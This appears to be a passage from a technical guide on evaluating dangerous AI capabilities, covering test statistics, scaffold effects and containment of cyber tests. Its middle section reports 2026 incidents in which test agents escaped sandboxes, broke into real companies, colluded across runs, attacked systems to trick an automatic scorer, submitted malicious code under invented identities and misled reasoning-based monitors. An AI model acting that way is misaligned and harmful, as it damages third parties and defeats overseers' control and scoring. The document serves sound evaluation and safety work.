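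Ratios are least reliable when the baseline success rate is near zero. Suppose the baseline had solved one task and the tools arm six. The ratio would be 6, more than twice the ratio for tools in the table, although the gain would be under 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 0.7 to 50. If the baseline had solved one more task by luck, the ratio would have dropped to 3. A high baseline also limits how large the ratio can be, since a condition can't multiply a 60% success rate by more than 1.67.

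Odds ratios don't have this ceiling, but people tend to read them as ratios of success rates. This causes little error when both rates are low, but when a rate rises from 50% to 90%, the ratio of rates is 1.8 and the odds ratio is 9. A report that gives the raw counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they want.

### Interaction between conditions

An interaction is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects don't predict, so its size depends on how the evaluator makes the prediction. If she adds the separate gains to the baseline, she predicts 4 + 6 + 4 = 14%. The combined arm reached 30%, so the interaction is 16 points. If she treats the arms as independent samples, the 95% interval is roughly 9 to 23 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

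She could multiply odds instead. Multiplying the baseline odds of 0.042 by the odds ratios for tools and fine-tuning gives predicted odds of about 0.232, or a success rate of 18.8%. The observed odds were 90 to 210, or 0.429. Dividing the observed odds by the predicted odds gives an interaction odds ratio of about 1.85, with an interval from about 0.8 to 4.3. That interval includes 1, which would mean no interaction, so the same 1,200 attempts don't establish an interaction on the odds scale.

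Neither the additive nor the multiplicative scale is correct in general. Suppose a break-in has two steps, finding a flaw and exploiting it, and the baseline model manages each step 20% of the time, so it completes both in 4% of attempts. Tools raise the chance of finding a flaw to 50%, which gives 10% overall. Fine-tuning raises the chance of exploiting it to 40%, which gives 8%. With both conditions, the model succeeds in 50% of 40%, or 20%, of attempts. This is 6 points above the additive prediction of 14%, even though neither condition made the other work better. The observed rate in the example is 30%, which is 1.5 times the 20% prediction, with an interval for the ratio from about 0.7 to 3.3. The extra 10 points could mean that the fine-tuned model uses its tools more skilfully, but they could also be chance.

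The choice of scale can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose the success rate is 4% at baseline, 20% under each of two conditions alone, and 40% under both together. Adding the gains predicts 36% for the combination, so the conditions seem to reinforce each other. Multiplying the odds ratios predicts 60%, so they seem to interfere. Evaluators should choose the scale when they register the plan, based on how the task works. For a release decision, the observed 40% matters more than either estimate of the interaction.

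### Classifying the arms

Suppose the threat model puts the threshold at 10%.

| Change | Success rate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Add tools to the baseline | 4% to 10% | Enabling |
| Add fine-tuning to the baseline | 4% to 8% | Neither |
| Add both to the baseline | 4% to 30% | Enabling |
| Add fine-tuning to a model with tools | 10% to 30% | Amplifying |
| Add tools to a fine-tuned model | 8% to 30% | Enabling |

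Fine-tuning gets no label by itself but triples the success rate of a model that already has tools.

The data clearly support only the label for the combination. The tools arm had 30 successes in 300, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 14%, and the fine-tuning arm had 24, which is compatible with about 5% to 12%. The true rate could therefore be below the threshold for tools and above it for fine-tuning. With both conditions, the range is about 25% to 35%, which is entirely above the threshold.

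### Success in at least one of k attempts

The rates so far come from one attempt per task. Many attackers can try again, so evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the baseline's 4% success rate, pass@10 would be about 34%.

But a model that averages 4% might have a 4% chance on every task, or it might always solve the same 12 tasks and never solve the other 288. In the second case pass@10 is still 4%, so with the threshold at 10% the baseline would get a different label. With only one attempt per task, the evaluator can't tell which case she has, so she has to run each task several times and calculate pass@k for each one before averaging.

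Pass@k can also overstate the danger when the user can't recognise the successful attempt. Recognising it is usually easy with a break-in, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. It is much harder with ten plans for a laboratory procedure when only one would work. A novice who can't identify that plan gains little from a high pass@10. Failed attempts may also set the attacker back, for example by alerting the defenders.

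A large k can also hide an effect. Success rates of 50% and 90% per attempt both give a pass@10 above 99.9% if attempts are independent. Evaluators should therefore choose k based on the threat model and use the same k in every arm.

### How many tasks the evaluator needs

Before the full run, the evaluator has to decide how large it should be. She usually wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a standard approximation for the number of independent runs per arm is

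n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard of evidence and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 4% against 10%, this gives (0.707 + 0.302)² ÷ 0.06², or about 283 runs per arm. With 100 runs per arm, the power would be 38%, so she would miss the effect of the tools more often than not.

| Effect to detect | Independent runs per arm |
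|---|---|
| 4% against 30% (both conditions) | 32 |
| 4% against 10% (tools) | 283 |
| 4% against 8% (fine-tuning) | 553 |
| Interaction of 6 points, with the single-condition rates as above | about 790 |

So 300 tasks are enough to measure the effect of the tools but not of fine-tuning. Interactions take more tasks to measure because the estimate combines the random error of four arms. The 16-point interaction was clear only because it was so large. If a test of this size found no significant interaction, that would be weak evidence that there is none.

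Using the same tasks in every arm lets the evaluator compare the arms task by task, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Suppose the tools arm solved 10 of the 12 tasks that the baseline solved, plus 20 others. Pairing shrinks the 95% interval for its gain from about 2–10 points to 3–9, and reduces the number of tasks needed for 80% power from 283 to about 158. The more the arms' successes overlap, the more pairing helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful. Pairing can't help that much in this example because the baseline solved only 12 tasks. Even if the tools arm had solved all 12, pairing would be equivalent to using only about 2.3 times as many tasks.

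Repeating tasks helps less than it appears to. Suppose the evaluator has only 30 tasks and runs each one ten times. She has 300 results per arm, but they aren't independent, because a model that solved a task once will probably solve it again. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task and m is the number of runs per task, the 300 results are equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, that is about 55.

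If she treated them as 300 anyway, her standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's random error, would be 57% too small. Mistakes of this size seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Repeated runs are still useful for estimating pass@k, or when only one particular task matters, but they provide little information about how the model would do on new tasks. The simplest remedy is to average each task's runs and treat each task as one observation. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for related results and can also allow for pairing. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fit a statistical model that also estimates how difficult each task is. NIST, which published their work, illustrated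 the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and reports that it often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 6 points on one set of tasks may be harder to achieve than 6 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to solve this by converting gains into training compute. They calculate the compute-equivalent gain, a ratio of two amounts of training compute, in four steps:

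1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One estimate concerns verifiers, models that rate candidate answers so that the system can submit the best one. Researchers trained a verifier on human judgments of every step in a solution instead of only on whether the final answer was right, which raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, a model with about 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller model. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

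Davidson and colleagues took their results from other papers rather than running experiments, and could often give only a lower bound on an enhancement's gain. If a small model with the enhancement beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. The researchers sorted the enhancements into five types, shown here with one example each.

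| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and similar aids | Over 20 for facts, mathematics and dates; none for translation | 1 |
| Prompting | Getting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores many possible actions and learns from its failures | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 |
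| Choice of solution | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 1 |

Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. This result was important in 2023 because it meant that people who could never afford to train an advanced model could still make one considerably more capable. In 2025, the AI Security Institute still cited a range of five to twenty times.

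These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which did not reason step by step unless prompted. Developers now train many models to reason and use tools before release, so asking for step-by-step reasoning adds less, and there may be no unenhanced version to measure in step 1. Step 3 requires a family of similar, efficiently trained models of different sizes, which outside evaluators rarely have. Davidson and colleagues had to rely on rough estimates of the compute behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

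The measure also fails on the tasks that matter most here. A model without a command line can't move through a company's network however much compute went into its training, so there is no C′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues recognised this and gave no figure for many scaffolds. A high value may also show only that extra training compute does little for a particular benchmark. They calculated a value of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning combined with a majority vote among answers, and considered some of the estimates in that set implausibly high.

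Even when the compute-equivalent gain can be calculated, it depends on how the evaluator runs the model. In one coding study, the gain from fine-tuning was much larger at ten attempts per problem than at 100. AISI has since found that raising the cap on the compute an agent may use during a test changes its measured capability. A single figure for the gain therefore means little unless it is reported with the budget for running the model.

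An evaluator also cannot safely estimate the combined gain from several conditions by multiplying the factors measured for each one. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain would be well below the product when the conditions help with the same task, but they could not check this because few studies reported enhancements both separately and together.

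## Running the tests without causing harm

The test arms that best show what a capable attacker could achieve are also the most dangerous to run, because the evaluator switches off safeguards and adds tools before anyone knows what the model can do with them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents (models running in a scaffold) had acted against real people or computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In all three cases, the testers had switched off the cyber classifiers (filters that block activity resembling a computer attack).

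### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and informed Hugging Face.

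Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable, so some findings are estimates.

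OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six runs. All six used test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it on. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular writes that one of these incidents, in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website, involved a few of its customers. Irregular doesn't name these customers, but OpenAI (2026) has confirmed that its own models also attacked a real website in an Irregular test.

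Anthropic first blamed the incidents more on operational failure than on the models, which had written in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were simulated. Anthropic later concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had been reckless. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. METR has agreed to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks.

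Irregular says these events occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at one in 10,000, a pilot of 300 runs would have only a 3% chance of producing at least one, so an evaluator can't conclude from a pilot without any that the full test is safe.

### Choosing a harmless task

Evaluators usually use a capture-the-flag task as a stand-in for a real break-in. The model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice system. Longer tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that takes many steps to get through. Tests of biological skills can use a harmless organism that requires the same techniques as a dangerous one.

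A proxy can overstate or understate what would happen in reality. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Its success rate against well-defended companies could be lower, because each task is designed to have a solution and a practice system may have no staff watching for intruders. But a practice network may also lack the forgotten machines and careless employees that make a real company easier to attack.

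The evaluator also has to check that the proxy task is solvable. Impossible tasks contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, and two of the three incidents in Anthropic's July report began when a model had trouble reaching its fictional target. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge can be solved in principle (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Irregular plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching website since the task was written.

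### Containing the test

Anthropic's default for cyber tests is now a sandbox without internet access, whose only outside connection is to the model. This makes the test less realistic because real attackers download tools and look things up. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for this reason. An evaluator could copy tools and documentation into the sandbox beforehand, but would have to guess which ones an attacker would want.

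She could also simulate the outside world. Socket, a software security company, describes tests with simulated attacks on maintainers in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. When Anthropic tested a model that it had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable scoring, another language model simulated the result of every action, so the model under test couldn't damage anything. The results of such a test depend on how well the second model imitates a real network.

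Isolation also makes the measurement more accurate. The OpenAI agents reached milestones together that METR thinks they could not have reached alone, so a score from those runs would partly reflect teamwork that the evaluator did not mean to test. Runs that share information also aren't independent.

Before each run, the evaluator should test every route out of the sandbox rather than rely on a description of the set-up. Anthropic also recommends asking the model under test to look for a way out, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it finds one, and people supervise it closely. These checks barely reduce realism, but they take time, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours per evaluation.

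The prompt should state which systems and methods are in scope. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A false claim of this kind may lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Limits also narrow what the test measures. For example, a criminal would deceive an employee to get a password, so the score from a test that forbids deception doesn't account for that method.

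### Monitoring and stopping

Anthropic has built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Cyber tests are harder to monitor because permitted behaviour also looks like an attack. Irregular found that most existing monitors flag legitimate actions, so a monitor must be given the scope of the exercise.

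A monitor that stops attempts by mistake can lower the measured success rate. In the invented four-arm test, the combined arm solved 90 of 300 tasks. If the monitor had wrongly ended 12 of the 210 unsuccessful attempts, the success rate without those interruptions could have been anywhere from 30% to 34%. The evaluator should report interrupted attempts separately instead of counting them as ordinary failures.

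Monitors that rely on the model's written reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this type on its incident transcripts, they missed the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The evaluator should therefore monitor network traffic as well as reasoning.

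An alert is of little use unless someone has already decided how to respond to it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop the run. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI has since said it plans to tighten network access, monitor models' reasoning more closely and centralise its incident response. It is also reviewing how it agrees stop conditions with outside testers.

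Testers should write a stop rule before the full run. The rule might end a run at the first contact with an outside address, pause every run in that arm, and name the person who may restart them. A real attacker would carry on, so stopping may keep testers from seeing what the model could have done next. With a short time limit they would miss more, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

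### Storing altered models and publishing results

A helpful-only or maliciously fine-tuned model remains dangerous after the test. Evaluators should restrict who can run it, record each use and delete copies they no longer need. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and is building controls to keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These measures hardly affect a developer's own tests, but they limit which attackers an outside evaluator can imitate.

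Limits on publication make a test's results harder to check, though they don't make the test less realistic. An evaluator can usually publish the test's experimental arms, the number of attempts, the success rates and the interrupted runs, but has reason to withhold working attacks, methods of removing refusals and the test tasks. To protect the organisations affected, Anthropic initially planned to release only one transcript from its incidents, lightly redacted.

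Giving independent investigators the full records is a partial remedy. METR could read over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report and limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This gives readers some assurance, but they still have to trust METR's judgment.

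### What AISI's live-internet runs can measure

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had left it on by mistake. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and wanted the agents to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. It also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July 2026.

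In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it.

The table gives AISI's counts by model. The number of Mythos 5 runs with such actions and the number of runs by other models are calculated by subtraction.

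| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The open internet and the missing classifiers alone don't explain why the agents attacked real targets. Under the same conditions, there were no such attacks in 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or in any run by the five other models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given those conditions, and he is right that the agents could not have made them without a connection.

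The counts also don't show how much internet access or the missing classifiers contributed. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. The best estimate of the effect of switching the classifiers off would be 8 percentage points if a matched arm with them on had produced no such runs, and zero if it had also produced ten in 122. AISI's *Incident Report* describes no arm with either the classifiers on or the internet off. AISI had planned to compare the two ranges, which had the same internet access and were both missing the classifiers.

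A matched arm for internet access would need a different outcome measure, because with the connection off, the number of actions on the live internet would be zero whatever the agent tried to do. A more informative design would give both arms a simulated internet, permit its use in one arm's prompt and forbid it in the other's, and count attempts to attack systems outside the range. This would measure the effect of permission rather than of the connection itself, but nobody outside the test could get hurt.

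The evaluator could run the classifiers afterwards on the recorded transcripts. Anthropic did this for its own incidents and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three main ones. This method is safe and uses few resources, but finding out what the agent would try after being blocked requires a live test arm with the classifiers on.

The arms would also have to be larger. Detecting a drop in the rate from 8.2% to 2% with the classifiers on would take about 200 independent runs per arm for 80% power, by the formula in the previous section. AISI's runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 19 actions are even less independent, since most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

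Anthropic has made a more closely matched comparison using the transcripts of its own incidents. It restarted models from a chosen point in a transcript, changed some of the evidence they could see and compared what they did next. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had no meaningful effect on Claude Mythos 5 until that evidence was unambiguous. These reruns isolate the effect of information at one point in an attack that had already begun, so they can't show how often a model would start one.

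## Testing tools and scaffolding

A scaffold turns a model's text into actions by running a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result. Changing the loop doesn't require retraining the model.

### What each part of a scaffold does

Suppose the task is to find a hidden file on the practice server. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then a command, such as one that lists a folder's contents. The scaffold runs the command inside the sandbox and adds the output to the record. If the output includes a folder called "backup", the model can look there in the next round. Without this loop, the model would have to guess the folder's name.

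Each part of a scaffold can raise the score or lower it.

| Part | How it can raise the score | How it can lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | The model can test a guess and correct it | Very long outputs crowd out the rest of the record |
| Browser or search tool | The model can look up facts it doesn't know | Irrelevant pages use up the budget |
| Memory | Earlier findings stay available in a task too long for the model to read at once | Lost or mistaken notes make the model repeat its errors |
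| Sub-agents (copies of the model that each handle part of the task) | Each copy has less to read, and several can work at once | A copy may lack information that only the main agent has |
| Choice among candidate actions | A second model can reject a bad action before it runs | A poor judge rejects good actions |

Small gains at each step can add up to a large gain over a long task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model can't undo a mistake. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes 11% of its attempts. If adding a second model to screen its actions raises the success rate per step to 90%, the first model finishes 35% of its attempts.

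### Adding one part at a time

The evaluator starts with the simplest scaffold that lets the model act, usually a short prompt and a command line. She then adds one part at a time without changing the model, and reruns the same tasks after each addition to decide whether to keep it.

She uses development tasks to decide what to keep or drop. The table shows an invented final run on 300 test tasks. The run includes the sub-agents, which had done badly in development, so that she can report the negative result.

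| Scaffold | Tasks solved out of 300 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 30 | 10% |
| Add notes that the model can save and reread | 48 | 16% |
| Add a search tool for documentation copied into the sandbox | 51 | 17% |
| Add sub-agents | 39 | 13% |
| Remove sub-agents, add a choice among four candidate actions | 66 | 22% |

With the threshold at 20%, letting the model choose among several actions is an enabling condition when she adds it to a scaffold that already has notes and search, but it might have raised the result with the bare command line only from 10% to 13%. Search added one percentage point here, which could easily be chance. Removing search from the final scaffold would show whether it matters more once the model can compare several actions.

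Two records help her interpret the results. One is the number of tokens each scaffold used. Writing four candidate actions takes more text than writing one, so part of the 5-point gain may come from the extra computation. The other is how often the model used each part. If it searched the documentation in only 5 of 300 attempts, the one-point gain shows very little about how much the documentation could help a model that read it.

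### How much a better scaffold adds

METR ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024 to estimate how much a model's dangerous capabilities might rise after a test if the developer, or someone who had stolen the weights, worked on it further. The experiment used 195 tasks in 12 families, from fixing a faulty server to answering difficult science questions.

In the first half, METR kept a basic scaffold and changed the version of GPT-4. The base model, which had only its initial training, scored 5%, and the post-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30%. This gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR left out the newer GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, so a change in score might not have come from post-training.

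The second half kept the June version and changed the scaffold in three steps:

1. The model called its tools through OpenAI's own format for tool calls instead of plain text.
2. It got tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structuring its reasoning, along with a revised prompt.
3. It proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

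Together these steps raised the score from 30% to 38%. Each figure had a margin of about 6 points either way, and the gain was not statistically significant. Because the second step changed so much at once, the experiment can't show which tool helped.

METR tentatively concluded that evaluators should test models already competently trained for this kind of work, and that such models are hard to make dramatically more capable afterwards. It still expected "substantial headroom to remain". The 5% may be too low, since METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt. The tasks were also mostly harmless, with question answering and reasoning making up 61% of the score and cybersecurity 2%. METR noted that OpenAI had probably trained its models less on dangerous tasks, so a better scaffold might improve results more on those.

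Later comparisons have found larger gaps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with more effort. Starace's own experiment used GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. It tested five models on 139 questions with three scaffolds:

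- ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- a design with three roles, in which the model plans, acts and rates its own progress
- a plan-first design, in which the model writes a full plan before it can use any tools

Three attempts per question made 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold.

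That 28-point gap leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models, and it shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as wrong. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool and no text editor, so Starace can't separate the effect of planning from that of the tools. All models ran with their reasoning modes off, which isn't how a serious attacker would use them. GPT-5.5's scores varied much less, by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

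Starace predicted in a pre-registered plan that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The gaps for Anthropic's three models, excluding the faulty attempts, were as follows.

| Model, from least to most capable | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

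The prediction held for the easier questions but failed for the harder ones. Dangerous tasks are usually hard, so an evaluator shouldn't expect scaffold testing to become unnecessary as models improve.

These results don't clearly contradict METR's. METR measured how much it could improve on a simple scaffold that already worked, whereas Starace measured the gap between the best and worst of three designs. There is now good evidence that a poor scaffold can hide much of a model's ability, but weaker evidence that an elaborate scaffold does much better than a good simple one.

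### When the scaffold changes the question

A scaffold can also change a score by changing what the model reads. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four sets of questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and one with a second agent as critic, each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points.

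In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the splitting usually removed the answer options. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras recorded, markers of answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in no more than five of the inputs to any of the separate calls. The lower score might therefore have come from the missing options rather than less safe behaviour.

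Gringras wrote 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form to study the effect of format by itself. Five models answered each version directly and through a scaffold that sent the whole question in three separate model calls and combined the answers. Some questions tested safety and others tested general and factual knowledge, so the table counts answers that were safe or correct.

| | Direct | Whole-question scaffold |
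|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 of 1,100 | 772 of 1,100 |
| Open-ended | 843 of 1,100 | 837 of 1,100 |

Changing the format moved the total by 65 to 71 answers, while adding the scaffold moved it by six at most. The totals combine opposite effects, since open-ended questions raised the sycophancy score by 19.6 points but lowered the general knowledge score by 9.2. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

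This comparison can't explain the drop under map-reduce, because every call in the comparison included the full question. Gringras therefore ran map-reduce again on 200 questions and included the answer options in every call.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
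| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For most of these models, then, much of the apparent loss of safety came from lost information. The repair also added an instruction to consider the options, so the split between the two causes isn't exact. An evaluator who gives a break-in task to sub-agents could run into the same problem. If a sub-agent never receives the target's address or the rules of the exercise, its failure is weak evidence about how skilled the model is.

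ReAct had a small average effect, but this doesn't show that tools are harmless. Its tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, and models called one in only 24% of the runs where tool use was recorded. Effects also varied widely between models. Under map-reduce, the sycophancy score fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 for Llama 4, while the average barely changed. Gringras measured how models tend to answer questions, so the results can't show how much a command line adds to a model's ability to attack a network.

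### When the scaffold does the work

Good scaffolds used to require a skilled programmer, but AI models can now write them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models build scaffolds for another model that was weaker than most of them. The tasks were 3,900 harmless questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. Each builder received the rules, 195 sample questions with answers and access to the weaker model. It then wrote a scaffold, tested it on the samples and revised it.

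The study, published in August 2026, covered 72 runs. In 57 of them the weaker model was GPT-5.4-mini, whose average accuracy rose from 0.488 to 0.763. The best run reached 0.912, close to the 0.939 of a human-designed scaffold. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 without a scaffold. Someone who tested both models without scaffolds would have ranked them correctly but badly underestimated what the smaller one could do.

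GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.17 to 0.22 when it wrote its own scaffold, so the model building the scaffold didn't have to be stronger than the one using it. An actor with access to only one weak model might therefore get much of the benefit without much programming skill, at least on tasks like these.

The gains depended on the target, though. In the other 15 runs, builders worked on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 0.761 and gained 0.110 on average. Its score fell in 9 of the 20 pairings of builder and question set. It already did well on some of those sets, so extra instructions and rules could fix only a few errors and risked making a larger number of correct answers wrong.

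In some runs, ordinary code in the scaffold answered nearly every question without calling the target model. Scaffolds that relied more on code generally scored higher. Many questions followed regular patterns, which the builders had turned into rules. The high scores in these runs therefore reflect the combined system, and mostly the code.

Whether the score comes mainly from the model or the scaffold may not matter for a risk estimate, because an attacker who can assemble the combined system gets the same capability either way. It does matter if a company reports the score as a property of the model. A simple check is to keep the scaffold and replace the model with a much weaker one. If the score hardly changes, most of it comes from the scaffold.

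The more closely a harmful task follows fixed rules, the better the result applies to it. Scanning a network for known flaws is routine enough that ordinary software already does it. Deciding what to do on an unfamiliar system is harder to reduce to code, so the 0.275 is a poor guide to how much a generated scaffold would help with a break-in.

### Two defensible scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, its maker, ARC Prize, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

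The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores came from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons, so a comparison at the same setting would be fairer.

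| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Even with no reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter beat the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also cost less, at about $19,000 for its 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness's 62.7% run.

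OpenAI had already offered an explanation for this kind of gap in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it reported only the combined effect of the two changes. But the results ARC Prize later published for Astra also support this explanation.

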